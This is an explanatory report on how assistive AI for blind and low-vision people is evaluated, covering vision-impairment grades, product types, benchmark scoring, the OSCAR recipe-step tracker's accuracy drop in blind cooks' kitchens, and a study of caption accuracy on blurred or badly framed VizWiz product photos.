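# Evaluating assistive AI for people with vision impairments: from curated benchmarks to users' own homes

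## What assistive AI does for people with vision impairments and how it is tested

Assistive AI for people with vision impairments is software that turns what a camera captures into speech, text or a warning signal for someone who cannot see the scene well or at all. It usually runs on a phone, sometimes on a pair of glasses. People use it to read their post, tell two tins apart, find a dropped key or check a train platform. Many current products rest on vision-language models, which relate images or video to text, either by scoring how well the two match or by answering in words. Developers often report how accurate these models are on images chosen in advance. Those figures do not measure how well a model works in a particular person's kitchen, with that person's camera and habits. Researchers have several kinds of test for this.

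### Degrees of vision impairment

Most people with vision impairments have some sight. Clinicians grade distance vision by acuity, which they write as a fraction. A person with 6/60 vision has to stand 6 metres from a chart to read what a typical eye reads from 60. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets the standard grades in its International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Under ICD-11's *9D90 Vision impairment including blindness* (2025), mild impairment begins below 6/12, moderate below 6/18, severe below 6/60 and blindness below 3/60. Blindness has three categories. People in the first can at least count fingers held up a metre away. The second extends down to light perception, the ability to tell light from dark without making out shapes. Only the third, no light perception, is total blindness. A very narrow field of view also counts as blindness, even if central vision is sharp.

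Legal blindness has a different threshold. The US Social Security Administration, in *Meaning of blindness as defined in the law*, sets it at 20/200 (6/60 in metres) or less in the better eye with a correcting lens, or a visual field no more than 20 degrees across. Many people who are legally blind in the US therefore have severe vision impairment on WHO's scale, and may well be able to read large print or recognise a face close up. The ICD-11 table has no row for "low vision", which ordinarily means sight that glasses or surgery cannot fully restore but that the person still relies on. The labels also overlap. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to describe their own vision, and one man chose low vision, partially sighted, legally blind and colour blind.

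At least 2.2 billion people have a near or distance vision impairment, according to WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023). That number includes many people who need only reading glasses. The best source for the split by severity is still *Trends in prevalence of blindness and distance and near vision impairment* (Bourne, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020), which also supplies the sight-loss data in the online atlas of the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness (IAPB). It estimates that 43.3 million people were blind in 2020, 295 million had moderate or severe distance vision impairment, and 258 million had mild impairment. So about 93% of people with impaired distance vision see better than WHO's threshold for blindness, and some of the other 7% can perceive light or count fingers.

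A large part of the 596 million people need glasses or cataract surgery rather than assistive AI. Bourne and colleagues counted people by how well they saw with whatever glasses they already wore, so the total includes people whose sight better glasses would correct. The leading causes of impairment worldwide are refractive errors and cataract, both treatable. WHO estimates that only 36% of people with impaired distance vision from a refractive error have received suitable treatment, and only 17% of those with impairment from cataract.

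How much sight people have affects what they ask for and how they hold the camera, so test results from people with low vision may not hold for people with no light perception, or the reverse. Someone with low vision can often see where a packet is, centre it, and ask only about the small print, while someone with no light perception may not know that the room is dark.

### Kinds of assistance in use in 2026

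The most familiar kind of assistive AI describes photos and answers follow-up questions. Be My Eyes, a company whose app began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers, now includes an AI describer built on OpenAI's GPT models. According to the company's *Be My AI*, the user takes a picture with the rear camera, receives a description, and can then tap "Ask more" to ask questions or add pictures from other angles. *Be My AI* and the company's FAQ, *Using Be My AI*, both state that the user can still call a volunteer afterwards. Microsoft's Seeing AI and the Envision app work similarly. An older service, VizWiz, sent a user's photograph and question to sighted people online, who often took a while to answer.

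Live video help also began with people, and people still provide much of it. Callers to Be My Eyes, which advertises more than 7 million volunteers, point their phone at something and a volunteer answers their question. Hadley, an American organisation for people with vision loss, has broadcast typical requests, such as which of two hotel bottles is the shampoo or whether the caller is at the right airport gate. Another service, Aira, connects its users to sighted assistants by video.

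AI now offers this second kind of help. Google's *Gemini Live* described in August 2025 how users could share their camera with the company's spoken assistant while talking to it. On 1 October 2026 Google began releasing Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision users on Android phones. It gives a running spoken description, answers follow-up questions and helps users aim the camera. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that if the camera has missed the object, the user may hear an instruction to pan right, tilt down or step back. Google's announcement, which a member copied to the AppleVis forum, suggests using the mode to read a food label, order from a menu in a dim restaurant and find things around the house.

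Smart glasses put the camera on the wearer's face instead of in the hand, which leaves both hands free for a cane, a guide dog's harness or a chopping board. The camera also follows the wearer's head. Organisations of blind people have taken up one mass-market product, the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Lindblom (2026), in *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit*, reported that in September 2026 the American Council of the Blind and a Detroit agency gave pairs to 20 veterans with vision loss. The glasses use the same sort of assistant as handheld devices, so they raise the same doubts about accuracy, though the camera angles differ.

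Step tracking is harder than describing a single photograph because the system has to follow a task as it unfolds, such as cooking a recipe or assembling a shelf. It has to work out from the images which step the person is on, which steps are finished and which the person has skipped. If it misidentifies the current step, it may give wrong instructions for the rest of the task. Researchers have compared how well systems track steps in edited cooking videos and in blind cooks' own kitchens.

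Obstacle warning has the longest history and the tightest time limit. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) traces it through 108 studies. The electronic aids that came after the cane and the guide dog used ultrasonic or infrared sensors to measure distance. They could signal that something stood 80 cm ahead, but not what it was. Later systems added a camera and a neural network that names the object, at first on remote servers and more recently on the device itself. They can also detect obstacles at head height, such as a low sign, which a cane misses because it samples the ground. These warnings are proactive alerts, which arrive without the user asking for them. Designers have to limit them because blind pedestrians listen to traffic and echoes to know where they are, and constant beeping interferes with this.

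Few of the research systems have become products. Zandi and colleagues cite an earlier review of 75 of them, none of which had reached the last stages of technical readiness. General-purpose assistants do not make up for this shortage. Google warns people not to use Guided Vision, a Gemini Live feature, to navigate, detect obstacles or replace a cane, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

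### How a model gets its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with agreed correct answers that testers use to score and compare systems. For example, a tester might give a model 1,000 photographs of groceries, with the same instructions for each, and check every output against the correct answer.

With a model that scores matches, the tester also supplies a list of candidate texts, such as "a tin of tomato soup" and "a tin of chopped tomatoes". The model converts the photograph into a long list of numbers and does the same for each text. A formula measures how similar the photograph's list is to each text's list, and the closest text counts as the model's answer. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of photographs. Step tracking is scored the same way. If the system correctly identifies 9 of a recipe's 12 steps from the images, its step prediction accuracy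 is 75%.

Free-form answers are harder to mark, since "tomato soup" and "a can of soup, tomato flavour" are both right. One common rule compares a model's answer with ten people's answers to the same question. The model's answer earns one mark if at least three people gave it, and a third of a mark for each person if fewer did. Longer descriptions need a person or another model to grade them against a written scale.

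A single accuracy figure also does not show how a system fails. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the image supports, such as a dosage that is not on the label. An abstention is a reply that the question cannot be answered from the image. Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and on the other 20 the first hallucinates plausible answers while the second abstains. Their accuracy is the same, but a blind person sorting tablets would be much safer with the second, because an abstention prompts them to take another photograph or call someone sighted.

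The score also depends on what the benchmark contains. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a label reader tested on flat, evenly lit pictures of packaging may have to read a dented tin held sideways under a dim kitchen bulb. Suppose a model is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones. If a tenth of the benchmark is blurred, the overall score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5%. If half of a user's own photographs are blurred, the same model scores 77.5% for that user. In this simple case, the tester can correct the score by measuring how common blur is in users' photographs and reweighting the results, but reweighting can't account for a condition that the benchmark never included.

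Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's conditions and tasks resemble those of real use. Testing whether an app can read a printed sheet aloud at an empty desk has low ecological validity if the goal is to learn whether it can help someone find the use-by date on a yoghurt pot with the fridge open and one hand full. A benchmark made entirely of pictures that blind people took at home could also have low ecological validity if sighted annotators made up the questions. They might ask about the colour of the curtains when the person holding the phone wanted to know whether the hob was off.

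### Four kinds of test, from the laboratory to the home

Tests on curated material use images or footage that someone filmed, edited or selected so that the subject is easy to see. They are the furthest from real use and by far the easiest to repeat. Once the answer key exists, a tester can run a new model through the test in hours, and every model gets the same inputs. This makes such tests good for ranking models and for catching updates that make a product worse, but they are a poor guide to how often the product will fail a particular user. The images and answers in public test sets can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

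Testing models on users' own recordings approximates real use more closely. Participants film or photograph their surroundings while doing their own tasks, and annotators then write the answer key. The test can show whether a model works on what these people's cameras actually capture. Most of the expense comes at the start, in recruiting participants, supplying cameras, labelling hours of footage, and removing faces, letters and prescriptions that nobody meant to share. After that, the recordings are as reusable as any benchmark, which helps when models change every few months. But the footage cannot change in response to a system's guidance, so a system that would have told the user to tilt the phone down gets no credit for it. A product like Guided Vision, which depends on users following its guidance, will look worse in such a test than it may be in actual use.

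Observed live use restores the exchange between the person and the system. The participant works with the system while a researcher watches, in the room or by video, and notes how long the task takes, where it goes wrong and when somebody has to step in. Researchers can learn only at this stage whether the person finishes the task, whether answers arrive in time to be useful, and what happens after a wrong one. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of a researcher's time, and tests near stoves or traffic need a safety plan. Testing a newer model means bringing everyone back. People also behave differently when observed, and the observer usually picks the tasks.

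In the last kind of study, participants use the system unsupervised for weeks and choose their own tasks. Researchers can learn what people use the system for, how often they return to it, and whether they come to trust it more than they should. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran a two-week study of this kind, using an application they built to imitate Seeing AI and Be My AI. After each use, participants could fill in a short survey, which the researchers stored with the photograph, the description and the conversation.

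A study like this gives researchers less control. Their participants knew that the application was recording them, which may have affected what they used it for. All were experienced users of such tools, some were travelling for the holidays, and the number of entries per person ranged from 5 to 62. A saved photograph does not always show whether an answer was right, since the dosage may be on the side of the bottle that the camera missed. Without a comparison, the study also cannot show whether people would have managed just as well with their usual methods, which is why researchers run randomised trials at home. Studies of this kind are also slow. The application ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the paper appeared in April 2026.

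## Recipe tracking in instructional videos and in blind cooks' kitchens

*Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tested a recipe step tracker on instructional YouTube videos and on recordings of people with vision impairments cooking in their own kitchens. The better version identified 82.8% of the steps in the YouTube videos and 66.7% of those in the kitchens, so its error rate roughly doubled.

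The tracker is called OSCAR (Object Status Context Awareness for Recipes). It is a technical pipeline for testing an idea, and nobody has cooked with it. The researchers' earlier, shorter paper, *OSCAR* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), reported the same accuracies in April 2025 and includes a few details that the full version omits.

### How OSCAR identifies a step

OSCAR begins with the text of the recipe. Recipes differ in how their steps are numbered and laid out, so GPT-4o first rewrites the steps in a standard format. OSCAR then combines the ingredient list with the instructions to produce short verb-noun phrases, such as "chopping carrots" or "sautéing mushrooms". One step can have several phrases, for instance "peeling carrots", "chopping carrots" and "storing carrots". Li and colleagues use these phrases to represent object status, the condition of an ingredient or tool at a given moment.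 A carrot looks different whole, peeled and chopped, and those changes are evidence of how far the cook has got.

For the baseline method, the researchers used two vision-language models, OpenAI's CLIP (2021) and Google's SigLIP (2023), which score how well an image matches a text. For each step, they divided the video of the cook performing it into five equal parts, picked a random point in each part and took the least blurred frame near that point. Each model compared the five frames with the text of every step in the recipe, and the step with the highest average score became the prediction.

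OSCAR adds two things to this method. It compares the same frames with the status phrases and averages those scores with the scores for the step text. It also applies a rule about order, which the researchers call a time-causal model. Once the cook has completed a step, the system can predict an earlier step only if it has never predicted that step before, which lets it pick up a step it missed.

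The rule is useful for a recipe like steak stir-fry, where the cook adds minced garlic twice, first with the steak and then, after taking out the half-done steak, with the vegetables. The two moments look the same, but the system has already predicted the first one, so it can assign the second addition to the later step.

OSCAR also keeps a log of the steps that seem complete, remaining or missed. An assistant could use the log to answer a cook who asks which step they are on, or whether the mushrooms have gone in yet. The researchers did not evaluate such answers.

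One of the YouTube videos, labeled Y19, shows how status phrases can correct a prediction. Someone is making burritos, filmed from directly above, with rice, refried beans, salsa, sour cream and guacamole all in view at once. With the step text alone, SigLIP identified only 25% of this video's steps. Li and colleagues give the following scores for step 3, and the last column adds the average.

| Recipe step | Similarity to step text | Similarity to status phrases | Average |
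|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.381 | 0.558 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.612 | 0.575 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.288 | 0.432 |

The prediction from step text alone is step 1, which is wrong. The status phrases match step 3 best, and averaging the two columns puts step 3 ahead by only 0.036. If step 3's status score had been 0.50 instead of 0.575, step 1 would still have won. The status phrases were not enough to identify the instruction to repeat the steps for each tortilla and serve, which looks like the steps it repeats, so OSCAR needed the order rule.

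The researchers credit object status with raising accuracy by more than 20 points, but the system they compare with the baseline also uses the order rule. They publish no overall scores for the status phrases without that rule. The rule may account for a good part of the gain, because the test presents the steps one at a time and in order. For example, if the system has correctly identified the first seven steps of an eight-step recipe, the rule excludes six of them and leaves two options for the last prediction.

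### The two sets of videos

The instructional videos come from YouCook2, a public collection of 2,000 YouTube videos covering 89 recipes. According to the University of Michigan's *YouCook2 Dataset*, they last a little over five minutes on average and are all filmed from a third-person viewpoint. Annotators marked the start and end of each step and described it in a sentence.

Li and colleagues needed ingredient lists, which YouCook2 lacks, so they compiled them from the videos and the publishers' notes. They also removed videos with little cooking, such as chefs talking or promotional clips. This left 173 videos, about 9% of the dataset, with 5 to 15 steps each and 7.7 on average. Videos with little cooking seem unlikely to make up the other 91%, so other reasons probably affected the selection, and the 173 may be easier or harder to track than YouCook2 as a whole.

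The home recordings come from 12 people, six men and six women, with an average age of 43. Eight were totally blind and four legally blind. Each cooked one everyday dish alone in their own kitchen, with their own tools and methods, and received $40. They wore a GoPro on the chest, which faces roughly where the hands are working. The sessions lasted 14 to 51 minutes. The researchers listed the ingredients and steps for each video and marked when each step began and ended. The videos averaged 8.1 steps.

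The two sets have similar numbers of steps per video, so random guessing would be right about once in eight tries in either. The number of possible answers therefore does not explain why the kitchens are harder for the model.

### How far accuracy fell

For each step, the researchers made three predictions, scored each one 100% or 0%, and averaged the scores. The table gives the step prediction accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets. The gaps and their intervals are calculated from the published figures.

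| Method | Instructional videos (173) | Home recordings (12) | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP with OSCAR | 82.8% (14.7) | 66.7% (18.7) | 16.1 | 4.1 to 28.1 |
| CLIP with OSCAR | 68.0% (19.0) | 58.4% (16.5) | 9.6 | −1.1 to 20.3 |
| SigLIP alone | 62.2% (18.0) | 41.9% (14.0) | 20.3 | 11.1 to 29.5 |
| CLIP alone | 41.7% (17.5) | 33.7% (21.8) | 8.0 | −6.0 to 22.0 |

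All four accuracies are lower in the kitchens. SigLIP, the better model, loses more than CLIP, which had less to lose.

OSCAR's additions raised accuracy in both settings, by 24.7 points in the kitchens and 26.3 on the YouTube videos with CLIP, and by 24.8 and 20.6 with SigLIP. Accuracy was still lower in the kitchens than on the videos. The gap grew slightly with CLIP, from 8.0 points to 9.6, and shrank with SigLIP, from 20.3 to 16.1, but either change could easily be due to chance.

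The evidence that OSCAR beats the baseline in kitchens is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap, because both processed the same 12 videos and Li and colleagues report a consistent gain across all 12. If OSCAR's additions made no difference and each video was equally likely to improve or worsen, all 12 would improve about once in 4,000 tries.

The intervals use Welch's method, which suits two groups that differ in size and spread. It takes the difference between the averages and adds and subtracts

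t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos, and t is a multiplier that depends mainly on the smaller group here, about 2.2. For SigLIP with OSCAR, the square root is √(14.7²/173 + 18.7²/12), or √(1.2 + 29.1), which is 5.5 points. Multiplying by 2.18 gives 12.0, so the interval runs from 4.1 to 28.1.

This calculation assumes that the published standard deviations describe the spread across videos, which the researchers do not state. The published standard deviation of 18.7 points for an average of 66.7% fits that assumption, because the standard deviation across individual steps, each scoring between 0 and 100%, would be at least 27 points.

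Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the kitchens. In the SigLIP calculation, they contribute 29.1 of the 30.4 under the square root, before rounding. Adding another thousand YouTube videos would therefore barely narrow the interval, while adding 12 more kitchens with the same spread would cut the margin from 12 points to about 8.

### What twelve kitchens can and cannot show

The data suggest that SigLIP does worse in blind cooks' kitchens than on instructional videos. The drop could plausibly be 4 points, which a cook might never notice, or 28, which would make the tracker useless for many recipes. For CLIP, both intervals include zero as well as a drop of 20 points, so the test cannot establish whether CLIP does equally well in both settings or much worse in the kitchens.

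These intervals cover only sampling error, and they assume the videos were drawn at random, which they were not. Li and colleagues note in the April paper that all 12 home videos came from a single country. The participants were also willing to wear a camera and cook for researchers, and they could already cook a meal independently. People who have recently lost their sight may search for longer and work in a less consistent order, and none of the figures apply to them.

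Each person also cooked only once, so a low score could come from the cook, the kitchen, the dish or how the camera sat on the chest that day. One session per person isn't enough to separate these causes. The same problem would make a comparison between the four legally blind cooks and the eight totally blind ones uninformative, and the researchers don't attempt one.

Twelve kitchens are enough to show that accuracy varies widely around the average. With OSCAR, it ranged from 40% in the video labelled V6 to 100% in V12, where the baseline had reached 40%. Someone buying a tracker would want to know which of those kitchens theirs resembles. The recordings also contain specific failures that no one had anticipated from edited videos, and one clear case is enough to show that a failure can happen.

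### Why OSCAR made mistakes in the kitchens

Li and colleagues explain in the April paper that two researchers looked for the causes by reviewing the badly predicted cases together and comparing the status phrases with the frames. This is a sensible way to discover problems, but Li and colleagues do not report how often each cause occurred or say whether they checked for the same problems in well-predicted videos.

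Several of their examples come from V4, where OSCAR's accuracy was 46.7%. The first step was to crack an egg and scramble it. Partway through, the cook went looking for a bin for the eggshell, and one of the sampled frames shows the search instead of the egg. OSCAR got the step wrong. Recipes rarely mention throwing away eggshells, wiping a counter or putting tools in order, yet every cook does these things, and they tend to take longer without sight. (Whoever labels such footage has to decide what to call them.)

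Later in V4, the cook chopped tomatoes into a bowl and then sliced a green onion. The bowl stayed in view, and OSCAR predicted that the cook was still chopping tomatoes. The order rule presumably didn't help because it excludes only steps before the last completed one, which was chopping the tomatoes. Preparing ingredients in advance and keeping them in known places is good practice for someone who cooks by touch, but it also fills the camera's view with things the cook has finished with.

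The models often mistook touching for the start of a new step. One cook returned to the bowl of chopped tomatoes several times and felt them gently before moving on. Li and colleagues place this in V4, although their April paper has it in V3. People who can't glance at the counter check by hand that things are where they left them, and they handle objects for longer while searching. In principle, status phrases should help, since touching a tomato doesn't change it, but a model comparing single images has no direct way to detect that nothing has changed.

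Substituted tools mostly hurt the baseline. One participant spread beans with their fingers, and another lifted food with a butter knife. If the recipe mentions a spatula and none appears, the image matches the step text less well. A status phrase about the beans depends less on the tool. This plausibly explains part of OSCAR's gain, though the researchers did not test it separately.

The remaining causes were problems with the images. Strong backlighting made the models focus on the background, and in dim kitchens they could not distinguish food from shadows. The chest camera sometimes pointed too high or too low to show the work surface, which a blind cook with wet hands cannot easily check.

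Li and colleagues give inconsistent explanations for OSCAR's 40% accuracy on V6, the worst video. In their section on lighting, they write that suboptimal light reduced accuracy to that level. In the section on camera angles, they attribute it partly to a camera that sat too high and caught only part of the cutting board while the cook washed and shredded vegetables. In their discussion, they write that the camera missed the board entirely and that accuracy was low "despite adequate lighting". Dim light and a badly aimed camera could both have contributed, but the paper's accounts of the lighting contradict each other. The cause matters to designers because dim light calls for a lamp, while a badly aimed camera calls for spoken help with aiming. Brightening the frames and scoring them again would be a simple first check.

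### Other differences between the two sets

The comparison does not establish that blind people's way of cooking caused the 16-point gap, because the camera, the cook, the dish and the editing all differ. YouTube videos show the cook from outside, usually with the dull parts cut out, while the home recordings are continuous and come from a camera on the cook's chest.

The University of Michigan describes YouCook2 as unconstrained, with people possibly filming in their own houses with cameras that are not fixed, so the contrast is not simply between studios and homes. Many of the videos may well still have the close-ups, consistent lighting and professional angles that Li and colleagues credited in April for OSCAR's better performance on the collection.

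OSCAR also did poorly on some of the YouTube videos. With SigLIP, it scored 42.9% on a 480p fried-rice video with steam over the lens, hardly better than on V6. With CLIP, it scored 22.2% on a wide shot of a whole kitchen. It scored 20% on a recipe for kimchi made from watermelon rind, apparently because CLIP associates watermelon with green skin and the rind is white. None of these problems is related to vision impairment. The wide shots suggest that a chest camera could have an advantage when it points the right way, since it is close to the food.

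Steps also last longer in the home recordings than in YouCook2. Dividing average video length by average number of steps gives a rough estimate of 40 seconds per step for YouCook2 and between 1 minute 45 seconds and more than 6 minutes for the home recordings. Five frames per step is so about one frame every 8 seconds in YouCook2, but one every 20 to 75 seconds in the home recordings. A single unrepresentative frame, such as one showing the search for the bin, makes up a fifth of the evidence for several minutes of cooking. Part of the gap may therefore come from the sampling method, and taking more frames from longer steps might recover some of the accuracy without changing the model.

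A control group of sighted people, cooking the same dishes in their own kitchens with the same camera on their chests, would help separate these effects. If accuracy also fell to around 67% for them, the camera and the lack of editing would be the likely reasons. If it stayed near 80%, the way blind people cook, or the difficulty of aiming a camera without sight, would look much more important.

### Following a cook in real time

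The test was also easier than live use in several ways, for both sets of videos. The biggest difference was that the researchers gave OSCAR the start and end of each step, so it only had to identify which step a stretch of video belonged to. A live assistant receives a continuous stream and has to detect that the cook has finished chopping and begun frying, or has stopped to look for the bin. OSCAR's five frames also included the final part of each step, so its prediction was available only when the step was almost over. And the researchers chose the sharpest frame near each point, while a live system has to use recent frames even if they are blurred.

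Two newer papers remove some of this help, although neither concerns blind cooks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026), a model receives an entire cooking video and a prompt to divide it into segments, match each one to a recipe step and list the steps that the cook never performed. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) is stricter and lets the system use only the video up to the moment of each decision. A step that never happened leaves no footage to detect, so the system still identifies skipped steps only after the video ends, which is later than a cook would want.

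OSCAR's order rule could also cause trouble in live use. Huh, Ashutosh and colleagues (2025), in *Vid2Coach*, observed eight blind and low-vision people cooking at home with an assistant on smart glasses. Participants often reordered steps so they could do several at once. One read ahead and prepared the ingredients for a hollandaise sauce while her bacon was frying. Under OSCAR's rule, a system that had recognised the bacon step and then the sauce step could not return to the bacon, even though it was still frying. For this reason, the assistant in *Vid2Coach* assesses each step separately.

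The 12 home recordings probably do not test this weakness much. Li and colleagues mention that some participants reordered steps, but they appear to have written the step lists from the recordings. If so, each list already follows the order in which that person cooked, so the cooking can almost never depart from it.

Step prediction is also only a small part of what a cook needs. Ning, Seo and colleagues (2025) make this point about OSCAR in *AROMA*, which describes a system that helps with the cooking as a whole and lets people report what they feel, smell or taste. Someone kneading sticky dough can feel its progress in ways a chest camera can't record. OSCAR has no way to use that information, and a tracker with 67% accuracy might be usable if it could ask the cook for it.

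### Newer models

As of December 2026, CLIP is five years old and SigLIP is three. Both compare one image with one piece of text at a time. Newer vision-language models can take in a series of frames with the recipe and an account of what has happened so far, and explain their answer in words. They would very likely do better on these recordings, but nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the test with a 2026 model.

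In a small experiment in *Vid2Coach*, Huh and colleagues tested models on 90 frames covering six actions, taken from the OSCAR home recordings and from footage that blind cooks had filmed with Meta smart glasses. Given a recipe step, the model had to judge whether each frame showed the step in progress, showed it complete, or was irrelevant to it. On the three actions from the OSCAR recordings, Google's Gemini 2.0 averaged about 84% accuracy when it had a written description of what each of these states should look like, and about 45% when it had only the recipe instruction. CLIP averaged around 30% with either kind of text, roughly what guessing among three answers would achieve.

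This result is not comparable to OSCAR's 66.7%, because judging whether a known step is complete is a different task from finding the right step among eight, and only about 45 frames were tested. Gemini 2.0 is also out of date. But the model and frames were the same for the 84% and 45% scores, so the difference comes only from the wording of the prompt. A rerun that gave a 2026 model only the step text could badly underestimate the model's ability.

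Better models should fix some of OSCAR's errors sooner than others. A model that keeps track of the last few minutes could work out that the tomatoes in the bowl are finished, and one with wider knowledge of food might recognise watermelon rind. But no model can see a chopping board that is outside the frame. At most, it can detect that the board is missing and prompt the cook to turn or tilt the camera. In Huh and colleagues' live sessions, Gemini repeatedly misjudged whether a pancake was done because the camera showed only the top, while the underside had already browned.

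Li and colleagues have put the 12 recordings online, so researchers could rerun the evaluation without visiting a kitchen. A rerun would be most informative if the model had to find the step boundaries itself and the researchers published the score for every video, including V6.

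## How blur, framing and rotation change accuracy on users' own photographs

The two sets of cooking videos differed in too many ways to show what caused the fall in accuracy. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) examined one possible cause, image quality, by comparing clean and flawed photographs of household products. Blind people had taken all the photographs with the same phone app, and the researchers gave each one to four vision-language models with the same prompt. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98.5% of the products in clean photographs and 74.9% in flawed ones.

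### What users want to know about a product

All the researchers are sighted, so they began by surveying users about their needs. The survey, in March 2025, covered 86 blind and low-vision people in the US who used screen readers and regularly used AI to describe images. About two thirds would mostly or always use AI without sighted help to read a food label, identify toiletries or work out what an unknown item at home was. More than 45% would do the same with a medication label, although several AI tools carry warnings against this.

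Respondents also rated how often they encountered errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). The most common was an accurate caption that left out critical information, which averaged 3.82. Partly correct captions averaged 3.32, inaccurate ones 3.24 and completely invented captions 2.66. These ratings cover only errors that people noticed. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked a product caption with a sighted person, so they may well have missed some invented captions that sounded plausible.

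A caption can be useless if it leaves out details and dangerous if it gets them wrong. One person wanted to know whether a packet held pork chops or neck bones, but the app described it only as a package of meat. Another respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, had an app that mistook canned pears for canned peaches. The caption "canned fruit" would have been correct but unhelpful.

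Garg and colleagues wrote an answer key with up to three parts for each photograph: the product, the brand and the variety. For one tin, the answers are kidney beans, Great Value and light red. A caption counted as correct only if it got every part right. When Llama described a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends as Lemon Head candy, it got both the brand and the variety wrong. Respondents also wanted expiry dates and ingredients, but the researchers could not read these reliably enough in the photographs to include them.

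### Choosing 1,859 photographs from VizWiz

The photographs came from VizWiz, the older service in which sighted people answered questions about users' pictures. Users took them because they wanted to know something, so the photographs reflect everyday use better than pictures that researchers commission. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) published more than 39,000 of them, with five captions each, in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*.

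Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, added image-quality labels to 39,181 photographs. Five paid online workers examined each photograph and reported any flaws, and a label counted if at least two workers chose it. Poor framing, meaning that part of a necessary item was outside the picture, affected 55.6% of the photographs. Blur affected 41.0% and rotation 17.5%, while excessive brightness, darkness and obstructions such as a finger over the lens each affected less than 6%. The workers could not recognise the content of 14.8% of the photographs because the quality was too poor.

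Chiu and colleagues also report that 51.6% of the photographs had flaws, which is less than the 55.6% that had poor framing. The two-vote rule probably explains the discrepancy, because a photograph gets both labels if two workers report bad framing and two others see nothing wrong. The share of flawed photographs therefore depends on how much agreement a researcher requires.

Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 photographs and kept the 14,398 that contained text and that at least three of five workers could describe. They classed a photograph as clean if at least four workers found no flaws and no more than one reported any particular flaw. They classed it as flawed if at least four reported the same flaw. This gave 2,599 clean and 5,432 flawed photographs. They excluded the other 6,367, which met neither definition.

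Four researchers then selected pictures of single packaged products, leaving out things like books, clothes and banknotes whose identity is hard to verify. They also removed clean photographs with even mild blur or lens flare. That left 729 clean and 1,696 flawed photographs. They wrote the answers, searching online when necessary, and a second researcher checked each one. They dropped photographs of products they could not identify, which reduced the flawed set to 1,130. Reviewing and labelling the flawed photographs took them more than three months.

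### Marking 7,436 captions by hand

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), Meta's Llama 3.2 90B (2024) and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B (2024). Be My AI and Seeing AI both use GPT-4-class models from OpenAI, so the GPT-4.1 results come closest to what many users were getting at the time.

Automatically scoring a caption by comparing its wording with a reference caption works badly for products. Suppose the reference is "a can of sliced pears in syrup on a counter" and the model writes "peaches" instead of "pears". Nine of the ten words match, so the caption scores well even though it misidentifies the product. The existing VizWiz captions were also poor references because the workers who wrote them gave varying amounts of detail and did not always identify the product correctly.

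Garg and colleagues decided against using another AI model to judge the captions, citing evidence that AI judges can overlook small errors, such as mistaking Diet Coke for Coke Zero. They did not test an AI judge on their own captions. *VIABLE* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark for AI models that judge assistance given to people with vision impairments.

Four researchers graded all 7,436 captions. They saw the models only as A, B, C and D, in random order, and could not see the list of image flaws. They accepted spelling mistakes and synonyms but not a wrong flavour, and they failed captions with major hallucinations, such as calling a 12-ounce can a 12-pack.

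To check that they were applying the rules in the same way, all four first marked the same 200 captions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The raters scored 0.859, so they disagreed about 14% as much as chance would predict. They then divided up the remaining captions and discussed the doubtful ones. High agreement does not guarantee that the rules were strict enough. For example, the raters passed a Molmo caption that gave Kellogg's as the brand of Honey Nut Cheerios, which General Mills makes, presumably because their answer key listed "Cheerios" as the brand.

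The scoring also counts both hallucination and abstention as errors. One blurred photograph shows a Yoplait yoghurt. GPT-4.1 described a can with a pink top and added that the brand and variety were not identifiable. Gemini described a Godiva chocolate, Llama a can of Dr Pepper and Molmo a bag of coffee. All four captions count as wrong, but only GPT-4.1's gave the user a reason to take another photograph. The prompt discouraged such warnings by telling the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. A product that asks for a better photograph could therefore be safer than these accuracy figures suggest.

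### Accuracy by type of flaw

The table gives the percentage of captions that got every part of the answer right. The rows for particular flaws leave out 87 photographs with other problems, such as poor lighting.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
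| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
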